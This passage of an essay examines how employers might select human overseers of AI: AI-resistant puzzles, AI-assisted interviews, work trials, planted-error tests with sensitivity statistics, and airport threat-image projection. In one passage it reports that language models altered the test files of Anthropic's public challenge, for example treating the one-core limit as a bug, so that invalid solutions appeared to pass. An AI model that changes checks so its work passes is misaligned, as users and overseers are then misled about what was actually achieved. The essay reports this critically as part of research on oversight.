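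Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, provide some support for using tests that AI cannot pass. They gave five models the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five deliberately odd ones, including one whose programs read like a play. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the odd languages the best result was 11%, and three worked examples barely helped. But a selection test is useful only if good applicants can do what the model can't, and most people would also struggle with these languages, which are hard by design as well as unfamiliar.

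*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) comes closer to Hume's puzzles because one of its five games, *TIS-100*, is by Zachtronics. None of the 14 small models tested solved more than three of the seven *TIS-100* tasks. Across all the games, though, the best model solved 56 of 92 tasks when it could see its errors and try again, up to five attempts in total. Another solved one task on its first attempts and 24 with retries. On *TIS-100*, nearly half of the first attempts were not valid programs, and the models' plans were generally better than their code.

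This makes the protection look weak. If a model fails mostly because it can't yet write the language, letting it run its code and read the error messages removes part of the difficulty. Applicants' coding tools already do this. The models in this study were also far weaker than those applicants have now.

The puzzles also resemble the job less than the original test did. Employers expect a test that resembles the job to predict performance because it is a small sample of the work, but nobody at Anthropic programs chips that hold ten instructions. A high score on the puzzles is relevant only if it reflects a more general ability to solve new problems, and if the job depends on that ability. Hume thinks the puzzles simulate "novel work", which is plausible for engineers who must repeatedly get the most out of new hardware. This is still an extra assumption, and the puzzles give fans of these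 games an advantage that the original test was meant to avoid.

A less realistic test can still be the better choice. Suppose the puzzles had a predictive validity of only 0.2, half that of the realistic test in the earlier example. An employer hiring the top 5% would get people who perform 0.41 standard deviations above the average applicant. That is half the gain from the realistic test before models could pass it, but twice the gain from that test when a model reaches the 99th percentile. Hume's reluctant conclusion that realism "may be a luxury we no longer have" makes sense given these numbers, but they depend on the puzzles having some validity and on models still failing them.

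### Does the new test work?

Hume reported two early signs of validity in January 2026. Scores matched the quality of applicants' past work well, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any applicant. Hume also thought luck might affect scores less than in the original test, since the puzzles are separate and a bad start on one doesn't affect the others.

This evidence is thin because Hume gives no figures and mentions only one strong colleague. The comparison with past work is also weak because Anthropic can already see past work on a CV. The original test was most valuable for finding people with little past work, and a correlation among experienced applicants doesn't show that the puzzles can do the same. Only data on later job performance can settle that, and Anthropic hasn't published any.

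No results for newer models on the puzzles are public either. Anthropic has released several stronger models since January, and Fable 5's result on the old test suggests that Opus 4.5's failures on the puzzles are no longer a good guide to how current models would do. Hume's first redesign also looked safe until Claude got more time to think, and Hume doesn't report giving Claude that extra time on the puzzles.

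Anthropic has not announced a fourth version. At the end of October, TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) still described the puzzles as the team's current test. Felix Rieseberg, the manager in the headline, runs a different team and had stopped using coding interviews that month. Rieseberg had no replacement yet and was looking through applicants' portfolios for small prototypes that showed taste and clear thinking. In an October survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, which TechSpot also cites, around 70% of employers had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out, so most employers seem to find supervision easier than inventing puzzles.

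### Could the method find good overseers?

Hume could run a draft test on a new model and know within hours whether the model had failed, because a computer counted the cycles. A policy memo has no comparable measure, so to learn whether a model fails a memo exercise, an employer needs people to grade the model's answers. Those graders may disagree or reward polished writing. The employer would have to repeat the grading for every draft of the exercise and every new model.

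In ggd.world's *should we end take home exams*, a university teacher describes setting out in 2024 to write take-home questions that would defeat AI. After a semester with 170 students, the teacher called take-home exams "seriously unreliable" and wanted to redesign teaching instead.

An employer can't make a policy exercise unfamiliar in the way Hume did with programming. It could invent a country with its own laws and ask applicants how those laws apply to an AI system, but the laws would still be in ordinary English, and models are good at applying rules they have just read. The verbal test that GPT-4 did so well on in 2023 used passages of this kind. Hume's puzzles require applicants to write their answers in an unfamiliar language, which isn't possible in a memo that an official has to be able to read.

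Reviewing AI outputs is a more promising test because it can be scored. If the employer plants errors in the material, it can calculate each applicant's sensitivity (d′) and compare it with a model's. To make the test AI-resistant, the employer would need errors that good applicants catch and models miss. Those are also the errors for which an organization most needs a human overseer, so using them would also make the test more realistic. However, such errors are likely to become rarer as models improve, and the employer would have to keep collecting new ones from real work.

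A test that AI cannot pass finds people who are strong where models are weak, but this helps with oversight only if models have the same weakness in the work being overseen. A model that can't program a tiny chip may read brain scans very well, and someone who beats it at the chip puzzle may have nothing to add to its reading of a scan.

How people approached Anthropic's published challenge is in some ways more relevant to oversight than their scores. On the first day, Anthropic received several solutions below 1,300 cycles, and every one was invalid because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. In a typical case, the model treated the chip's use of only one core as a bug and "fixed" it. Some submitters may have known, but Anthropic responded by explaining how to check, which suggests that many had trusted the result without checking. A single command would have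 shown them that the test files had changed. An employer selecting overseers would want to know which candidates run that command, and can't learn this from their cycle counts.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce, so they have to choose what to check. Puzzles with a fixed goal and an automatic score measure little of a candidate's autonomy or judgment.

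Most organizations that hire overseers would also find Hume's method hard to copy, because Hume is an expert in the work being tested and could try models before their release. A hospital or ministry can check its test only against models that applicants already have, so it may not discover that the test has failed until after a round of hiring. If it uses an AI-resistant test anyway, it should run the best available models on the test several times before each round, with long thinking times, and keep a supervised stage in reserve.

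## The case for testing people while they use AI

In an AI-assisted test, applicants may use a model, and the employer scores either the joint result or what the person adds. Supervised tests and AI-resistant tests, by contrast, are meant to keep AI from affecting the score. The main argument for AI-assisted tests is that overseers will have AI at work, so a test without it measures the wrong thing. According to Exponent's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026), Google's chief executive wrote in April that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. Judging a model's output is a large part of those engineers' job, and a test in which they write everything themselves doesn't measure how well they do it.

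Fairness is another argument for letting applicants use AI during the test. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, 30 people took 30 of the 50 posts because only they used AI. If everyone may use it, applicants can no longer gain an advantage by using it against the rules.

But allowing AI restores the test's validity only if people still differ after they have all used the model, and differ in something the job requires. If all 1,000 applicants copied the same model's answers, they would all tie, and the employer would be choosing at random again.

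### Three scores

An employer can score three things:

- The joint result is the quality of the finished work, whoever did it.
- The gain over AI alone is the joint result minus what the model scores on the same tasks with nobody helping.
- The quality of the process is what the applicant checked, rejected and changed, and whether those decisions were right.

Suppose the AI alone scores 88 out of 100, and two applicants take the test both with and without it.

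| | Applicant X | Applicant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 70 | 80 |
| Score with AI | 91 | 84 |
| Gain over AI alone | +3 | −4 |
| Gain over own unaided score | +21 | +4 |

Y scores 10 points higher than X without AI but 7 points lower with it. An employer that tested people only without AI would hire Y, who makes the model's work worse.

The joint result and the gain over AI alone rank X and Y in the same order. This will always happen if everyone gets the same tasks and the same model, because the employer subtracts the same score, here 88, from each joint result. The gain is still useful because it shows whether a person working with the model did better than the model alone. Without it, an employer could think a joint score of 84 was respectable when the model would have scored 88 by itself. The last row of the table is a poor substitute because it favours people with low unaided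 scores, who have more room to improve.

How can someone who gets 80 alone drag down a model that gets 88? Suppose the test has 100 questions, of which the model answers 12 wrongly. Then

gain over AI alone = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled.

X might correct 4 of the model's errors and spoil 1 right answer, while Y corrects 5 errors and spoils 9 right answers. If we count each change as a rejection, X's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9 and Y's is about 1.1, so X is better at telling wrong answers from right ones, and Y is more willing to reject both. Y catches one more error than X but spoils eight more right answers, so the employer should prefer Y if a missed error does more than eight times as much harm as a spoiled answer. The joint result doesn't show these differences, since someone who corrected 9 errors and spoiled 6 right answers would also score 91.

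People like Y may trust their own answers too much. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* describes a study in which people with lower ability, who had the most to gain from AI, also tended to judge their ability least accurately. The researchers think people can learn to judge it better, so a poor gain may sometimes be a reason to train an applicant instead of rejecting them.

An employer can't calculate the result of the joint test from the model's score. In *ChatBench*, researchers had people answer benchmark questions by chatting with one of two models, and collected 7,336 conversations on 396 questions. The AI's accuracy on its own did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

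### How many tasks it takes

X's gain of 3 points may be luck. A model can give different answers to the same question, so its score varies from run to run. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and that an applicant's joint score varies as much from one sitting to the next. The difference between one sitting and one run then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so an applicant who adds nothing would show a gain of 3 or more about 30% of the time. The 7-point gap between X and Y could also be luck, since two equally good applicants would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

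The employer can easily run the model 100 times, which gives its average score to within about 0.4 points. But the applicant's own score still varies by 4 points, so an applicant who adds nothing will still show a gain of 3 points or more about 23% of the time. Averaging eight sittings would reduce that to about 2%, but few applicants would agree to take a two-hour test eight times. Using many short tasks in one sitting would help in the same way, provided that a mistake on one task doesn't affect the others.

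The problem gets worse as models improve. If the model gets 97 of 100 questions right instead of 88, it makes only 3 errors, and the employer needs four times as many questions to see how an applicant handles 12 errors.

Scoring the process gets more information out of each task, because every check and change is a separate observation. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that assessment must examine how people achieve gains with AI, including whether they keep an active role. But graders have trouble scoring this consistently. In *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), a small-sample study that tried to identify traits in how people work with AI, human raters agreed with each other only moderately, and AI raters could score only some of the traits reliably. Agreement was relatively high on how specifically users point to evidence of an error, which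 is encouraging for hiring overseers, but minimal on how specifically they describe the context of their task.

Applicants will also adapt to process scores. If they know that graders reward challenging the model, they will challenge it more, including when it is right. Graders therefore need to know which challenges were justified, and can't just count them.

### Is working with AI a separate skill?

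If people who reason well alone also do best with AI, an employer could use an ordinary supervised test instead of testing people while they use AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) is the most direct study of whether they do. In it, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people alone got about 56% right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the users, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

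Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how able each person is from the same set of answers. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that using two abilities predicted the answers better than using one, by about five times the standard error.

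Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks, predicted success with AI but not success alone. A user who is good at this realizes that the model doesn't have the question and pastes it in, while some participants just typed "Help me answer this question". Riedl and Rosas estimate that a person with no theory of mind would gain nothing from AI, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial benefit or loss.

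The result most relevant to oversight is that people did better with AI than without it on questions the AI could not solve alone. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve (a correlation of 0.80). So the participants were not just copying the AI's answers. But this isn't evidence that they were good at spotting errors, because a model that fails a question alone may still supply a useful fact or get the answer right after a better prompt.

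Working well alone and working well with AI can be closely related even if they are separate abilities. The participants who did best alone also did best with AI, though weaker ones gained more. "High-skilled people remain high-skilled with AI," Riedl told Northeastern University, adding that there is "no special AI skill", only old-fashioned soft skills. If he is right, employers could look for those skills without an AI-assisted test. But they would have to supervise any test of soft skills to keep candidates from using AI, since models beat people on standard tests of emotional intelligence.

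No independent team seems to have repeated the study. Riedl and Rosas reanalyse the same data, and Riedl is an author of both papers. The closest to a replication is a small pilot by Ming (2026), reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Seventy-seven people in teams of three, some with AI and some without, each gave probabilities for real events on the prediction market Polymarket. Ming measured error with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and a person who always answers 50% gets 25.

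Among the 42 people with AI, those who rated higher on perspective-taking made smaller errors (*r* = −0.32), while general cognitive ability had almost no relation to error (*r* = −0.10). Among those without AI, cognitive ability was much more strongly related to error (*r* near −0.45). This fits what Riedl and Weidmann found. But with groups this small, a difference this large between the two cognitive ability correlations would arise by chance about one time in ten, and teammates who discuss the same questions are not independent of each other.

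Ming also sorted the people with AI into three styles after watching how they worked:

| Group | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone | – | 5.5 |

The people who used AI to check their own guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They were asking a model to confirm their view, whereas an overseer has to examine the model's view, so this result doesn't show that they would be poor overseers. The two most interesting groups had nine people each, so these results are mostly useful for planning a larger study, which Ming is preparing. The styles are also not standard categories. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 60% of 244 consultants counted as "cyborgs". Ming uses the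 same name for the last group in the table, which made up 21% of Ming's AI users.

*Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity*, a larger piece of research with 442 participants across two studies, suggests the opposite about cognitive ability. It also identifies creativity with AI as a separate ability, but people who were more creative or more intelligent without AI did clearly better with it. In the second study, this was true even though the tasks with AI were entirely different from those without it. Taken together, the research suggests that skill with AI is partly separate from solo skill, but not separate enough for an employer to ignore solo skill.

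The separate part may also be easier to teach. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments. On average, people using AI in those experiments did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, but there were tentative signs that they did better when they learned afterwards whether their answers had been right. An applicant who has never had such feedback may score badly on the test but improve quickly on the job.

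### When the assisted score points the wrong way

One recent experiment should worry any employer that plans to hire people based on their results with AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an AI assistant while playing the end of a game of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The participants then played two similar positions alone. The researchers excluded people who considered themselves skilled players, and they gave the assistant the best next move in advance so that its advice would always be sound.

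Among the 97 people who finished every round, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Of the 29 who won the assisted game, 18 then did poorly alone, while 45 of the 68 who didn't win it did well alone. How people used the assistant seems to explain this. Those who asked it which move to make tended to score higher with it and lower without it, while those who explained their own reasoning to it tended to do better later.

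One participant opened with "where?!", typed "now?" four times, and won the assisted game after a 68-second conversation. Playing alone, this person averaged 24 of the 64 discs, well below the typical 28.5. Another participant asked about general principles, never requested a move, and lost the assisted game with 19 discs. This person then averaged 36 discs alone, tied for the best result in the study.

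The study doesn't show that asking for answers makes people worse, since those who reasoned aloud may have been more attentive to begin with. The assistant was also unusual because it was never wrong about the next move, so copying it was the best strategy. But a hiring test is similar when the model can do nearly all the tasks, and the joint score then ranks people partly by how willing they are to copy.

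*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles, where people's performance while using AI overestimated how well they did afterwards without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, accordingly advises organizations to measure people's competence without AI as well as their output with it. But this advice is meant to help organizations monitor their own capabilities, and the review repeats warnings against judging individual workers by scores for collaboration skill. That caution seems right for any test that would decide by itself who gets a job, because these measures are so new.

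### Employers that have tried it

Software companies were the first to test people while they use AI. In June 2025, the design software company Canva announced that it expected engineering candidates to use AI in technical interviews. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that the company's old questions had stopped working because AI tools solved them in seconds. The new questions are larger and vaguer, such as building a control system for take-offs and landings at a busy airport. Interviewers look at how candidates break the problem down and whether they can find and fix faults in the AI's code. In the pilot, candidates with little experience of AI often struggled, which Newton attributes to poor judgment about when the model's suggestions were wrong.

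According to TechRadar's *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews*, Meta said that interviews in which candidates use AI resemble the job and make cheating with AI less effective. Exponent reports that an interview of this kind has replaced one of Meta's two on-site coding rounds since October 2025, and the other still excludes AI. Candidates spend an hour fixing and extending an existing program with help from a chatbot that can't edit the files itself, and interviewers assess verification as one of four criteria.

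Google this year began piloting interviews for some junior and mid-level posts in the US in which candidates read, debug and improve existing code with the company's Gemini model. Interviewers assess both how candidates prompt the model and how well they check its output.

Consulting at McKinsey is closer to policy work. In a pilot described in the Irish Times' *McKinsey challenges graduates to use AI chatbot in recruitment overhaul* (2026), candidates analysed a business case with the firm's own AI tool, and interviewers looked for the "curiosity and judgment" to challenge what it produced. Management Consulted's *McKinsey Lilli Interview* (2026) reported that by July the AI interview counted as much as McKinsey's other interviews, though only some offices used it.

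No employer seems to have published data linking scores on an AI-assisted interview to later job performance. Newton writes that Canva's interviews provide "strong predictive signals about candidate performance", but gives no figures, and the post describes a pilot, so the people it selected can't have worked there for long. Any data linking scores to performance would go out of date quickly, because a correlation measured with one model may not hold for the next.

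Weak but useful evidence supports adding an oral defence to these interviews. Jenney (2026), in *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, recalls hiring for an AI start-up that allowed any AI tool. One candidate had a correct solution but couldn't say what its first line did, and around 20% of candidates could not explain their solutions. This is one interviewer's recollection, but a score for the finished code would have missed the problem. Datadog, a software company, tells candidates to expect live questions about their take-home assignments and, in its AI coding interviews, about how and why they used AI.

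### What universities have done

Universities faced this problem earlier and at a larger scale. Some no longer try to make every assignment both realistic and cheat-proof, and use separate assessments for the two aims. The University of Sydney, for example, divides assessments into secure and open ones. Secure assessments are supervised and establish what a student can do, and teachers decide whether to allow AI in them. Open assessments are mainly for learning, including learning to work with AI, and students may use it because the university couldn't enforce a ban on work done at home. Not every course has to rule out cheating, as long as the whole degree includes enough secure assessments.

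Meta's pair of coding rounds follows the same logic. An employer could likewise set a minimum score on a supervised test without AI, then compare the applicants who meet it on a test with AI. In the example, a minimum of 75 would exclude X, so the employer first has to decide how much unaided skill the job needs.

Many teachers also assess process as well as product by asking for drafts, records of AI conversations or an oral explanation. Some evidence suggests that the conversations are informative. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which students who used AI to understand concepts had better outcomes than those who used it to get solutions. They also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to a model improved students' practice work but harmed their later performance without it. Marks based only on the AI-assisted work would therefore have rewarded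 students who went on to do worse. A version designed to make students think avoided much of the harm to later performance.

The results of the redesigns are harder to interpret. British University Vietnam introduced a five-level scale for how much AI students may use in each assignment, and reported in 2024 that AI-related misconduct fell and pass rates rose. But misconduct falls almost automatically when a university permits what it used to punish, and pass rates can rise because AI does more of the work, so neither change shows that marks became a better guide to what students can do.

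### How a joint score can mislead

Hume objected to making applicants beat Claude because their best strategy might be to sit back and watch. That is a serious problem for a timed task in which applicant and model build something together, but less of one when the applicant reviews work the model has already finished. An employer can also ask applicants to submit their own answer before they see the model's, then let them revise it. One sitting then gives an unaided score and a joint score, and shows which revisions were right.

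Deference is harder to deal with. In the example, a person who copies every answer scores 88, which is 4 points above Y and only 3 below X, but catches none of the model's 12 errors and would be useless as an overseer. The employer can reduce the reward for copying by choosing more tasks that the model gets wrong. If it were wrong on half of them, a copier would score 50, while X and Y would both score about 66 if they corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates as before. Those rates would probably change, because people who keep finding errors become more suspicious. Their scores on such a test may therefore exaggerate how closely they will check a model that is usually right.

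Applicants who pay for better tools may also get better scores. In Riedl and Weidmann's study, the choice of model made a difference of 6 percentage points, almost as much as the gap between X and Y. Canva lets candidates bring their preferred tools, which leaves this advantage in place. Google supplies Gemini, and McKinsey now has everyone use the free version of ChatGPT. People who have practised more still have an advantage when everyone uses the same tool, but practising with free tools costs little, and Canva tells candidates in advance that they will need practice. Applicants tested at home can consult a stronger model on a second device, so an employer that wants everyone to use the same AI has to supervise the test.

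## The case for judging people on real or realistic oversight work

An employer can also give applicants some oversight work and see how well they do it, rather than infer their ability from other tests. Personnel psychologists call a piece of the work itself a "sample", and a reasoning test a "sign" of future performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that samples of a particular job tend to predict performance better than signs such as general ability or personality. Samples are especially attractive for selecting overseers because an employer can use them without knowing exactly which abilities good oversight depends on, which researchers don't yet know.

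The employer can try applicants out on real work, plant known errors in material they review, or look at how their past judgments turned out.

### Work trials

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and what risks they pose, hires people to evaluate whole systems. According to its *Careers* page, most applicants go through some combination of a coding screen, take-home work tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person work trial of about two days. METR covers travel and lodging, and pays for work tests and trials where visa and other rules allow it.

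METR evaluates candidates "primarily through work tests" and usually holds a trial too, according to its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. It wants researchers who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations". Any evaluator of AI needs a similar skill, and a CV gives little evidence of it.

In a general-interest posting from January 2023, still online this year, METR (2026) describes one to three work tests and then, ideally, a longer trial of one to four weeks. A two-day trial is much easier for applicants, but they may finish only two or three tasks, which gives assessors less evidence.

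Other employers are adopting work trials because AI has made CVs and interviews harder to judge. Employee Benefit News' *Hiring managers use work trials as AI resumes make interviews harder* describes trials lasting from a week to several months, in which applicants do real tasks alongside potential colleagues. Dulski, whom the outlet interviewed, says the most effective employers decide beforehand what results they want from the role and score the trial against those results.

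That advice matters especially for oversight because a reviewer can look careful and still miss important problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

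An assessor watching these people would have seen them prompting, reading and testing, but could not have told who was overseeing well without knowing about the defect. A work trial for overseers should therefore include at least one defect that the assessors know about.

### How well work samples predict performance

A widely cited 1998 review put the predictive validity of work samples at 0.54, the highest of the methods in the table. Sackett and colleagues now put it at 0.33. The table's last column gives the value that a method's validity should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

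| Method | 1998 estimate | Newer estimate | Low-end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The estimates fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had overcorrected for the tendency of people already hired to have similar scores. Those reviews had taken the size of the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study, but about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees. Employers had rarely used the test in question to hire those people, so their scores needed little correction.

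Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading". They argue that some differences between methods may reflect how restricted each set of scores was rather than how well the methods work. In their reply, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) say that most of these criticisms are unrelated to their cautious approach to corrections. The order of the methods in the table is therefore less certain than it looks.

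Either estimate would make work samples useful. Suppose an employer tries out four finalists and hires the one who does best. With a validity of 0.33, that person should perform about 0.34 standard deviations better on the job than one picked at random from the four. With the old figure of 0.54, the gain would be 0.56.

Neither figure comes from studies of overseers, and both are for work sample tests rather than trials lasting days. Sackett and colleagues also note that work samples don't suit jobs that people learn after being hired. A hospital that trains its staff to use an AI tool can't fairly test applicants on that tool, though it could test how they review a colleague's report.

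Judging people on realistic work isn't necessarily fairer either. On average, White people scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black people on work samples, 0.79 higher on cognitive ability tests, and 0.23 higher in structured interviews.

Structured interviews are cheaper than trials and have higher average validity. A trial is worth the extra cost only if it reveals something an interview doesn't. For oversight it probably does, because an applicant who feels confident about checking AI work may still miss errors in it, as many of Dissanayake's participants did. But there seem to be no data comparing the two methods for oversight jobs.

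### Building a test with planted errors

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain how an organization could measure its staff's ability to catch errors. Their method is a proposal, not a validated standard, but an employer could adapt it for hiring:

1. Decide which errors the overseer must catch, such as invented citations or wrong doses. The test measures only the kinds of error it contains.
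2. Collect outputs that applicants can't have seen, and have experts check each one independently. Drop any that they disagree about.
3. Plant one known error in some of the outputs and leave the others sound.
4. Try the test on existing staff, and remove errors that everybody catches.
5. Ask applicants to accept or reject each output and to say what is wrong with the ones they reject. This shows whether they found the error or were just suspicious.
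6. Count false alarms as well as misses.

If the overseer will normally have an automated checker, Gan and Gan would test candidates with and without it, so the employer learns how much of their performance depends on the checker.

### Two reviewers and forty outputs

Suppose two applicants each review 20 flawed and 20 sound outputs. The formulas for sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) give these results:

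| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 32 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.71 | 1.28 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.18 | −0.64 |

B catches more errors because B rejects far more outputs of every kind, but B is worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. If the employer got A to reject more readily, until A also caught 90% of the flaws, A would wrongly reject about a third of the sound outputs, compared with half for B.

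The difference in false alarms matters more when flaws are rare. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, B would catch seven or eight more flaws than A but would also wrongly reject over 330 more sound outputs. Choosing B could still be worthwhile if a missed flaw might kill someone.

However, 40 outputs are too few to establish that A is more sensitive. By the standard approximation that Gan and Gan use, the standard error of d′ is about 0.46 for A and 0.47 for B, so A's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.6, and B's from 0.4 to 2.2. Two equally sensitive reviewers would get d′ estimates at least as far apart as A's and B's about half the time. The hit rates are also uncertain, since someone who catches 15 of 20 errors might catch anywhere from 53% to 89% in the long run.

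The test is better at measuring response bias. The gap in c between A and B is about two and a half times its standard error, so B almost certainly rejects more readily. But this result is less useful, because response bias is probably easier to change after hiring.

A is still more likely to be the better reviewer, which is reason enough for an employer to prefer A. But the test would need about 180 flawed and 180 sound outputs for a sensitivity gap this size to be statistically significant. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 12 hours, most of a two-day work trial. A shorter test can identify people who catch almost nothing, but it can't reliably rank good reviewers.

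### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration would soon show screeners fictional images of guns and other threats at random and record their responses. The UK has regulated the use of the same technique for cabin baggage, and the defence company QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported this use for over 20 years.

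The software adds an X-ray image of, say, a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and immediately learn whether it was fake. Airports use the results to monitor employees, not to choose applicants. EU rules require more training for screeners who score below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 images per screener, while 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They cite advice that 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but that decisions such as hiring require at least 0.8.

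They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of the test. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

new reliability = *k* × *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*].

By this formula, a test with 20 fictional threats would have a reliability of about 0.27. Applicants probably differ more than trained screeners do, so a hiring test might be more reliable, but 20 planted errors are still a weak basis for choosing someone. The average screener saw 345 fictional threats every six months, which gives a reliability of about 0.87. An employer that plants errors in the outputs a new overseer reviews during probation could therefore learn much more than it can before hiring, if the overseer reviews enough outputs.

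Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found the item 79% of the time. Screeners whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

This is probably the best evidence that planted errors measure the right ability. But the comparison used over 1,000 fictional threats per screener on average, including some from after the covert test, so it doesn't show that a short test can predict later performance. An earlier study by other researchers found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

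The airport's data had two weaknesses that an employer should avoid. First, they included no usable false-alarm rates, because screeners also stop bags for reasons such as too much liquid. A system that recorded only hits would rank B above A.

Fictional threats were also easier to find than real ones. In an earlier study, screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. Easy test errors matter less if the same people still score highest, as they tended to here, but someone who catches 90% of planted errors won't necessarily catch 90% of real ones. An employer can make its test harder by using mistakes that an AI made and the employer's staff at first overlooked. Even those are probably easier to find than the average real mistake, since somebody eventually found them.

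Applicants will also be more alert during a test than at work. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said they checked less once the AI seemed to be doing well, and another said that seeing an AI cite a nonexistent article reminded them to check more. A test in which half the outputs are flawed keeps applicants suspicious throughout. The airport added threats to only about 3% of bags, but at that rate an applicant would have to review nearly 700 outputs to see 20 errors. The employer should at least give everyone the outputs in the same order, so that an obvious error doesn't put only some applicants on guard just before a hard one.

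### Checklists and empirical tests

Regulators face a similar choice when they assess whether an organization's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that an overseer has had training, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. An overseer could meet all these criteria and still never catch an error. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set time, and the auditor would check whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions they should have.

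Langer and colleagues would still use checklists, because empirical tests require people who can design and interpret them, and the results may not apply to another setting. An organization might also have to repeat the tests whenever the system or the staff changed. The researchers suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

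Their proposal concerns the whole oversight arrangement, so a bad result might come from a confusing screen or an excessive workload rather than a poor choice of overseer. Still, an employer could use the same planted errors both to choose people and to show that those people have the "necessary competence" that Article 26(2) requires. Such evidence would be more convincing than a training certificate, though the law doesn't require it.

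### Track records

An applicant may already have made judgments whose outcomes are known, such as forecasts or decisions to accept or reject outputs. Checking these judgments takes little of the applicant's time, and they were made in real situations where the applicant wasn't performing for an employer.

A record has to be long to be informative. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct probability for every event, and another is always off by 10 percentage points. If the true probabilities are all 20% or 80%, their average Brier scores should differ by only 1 point, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 25. A gap that small would take about 250 shared questions to become statistically significant, or nearly five years at one question a week. If the second forecaster is always off by 20 percentage points, about 60 questions are enough.

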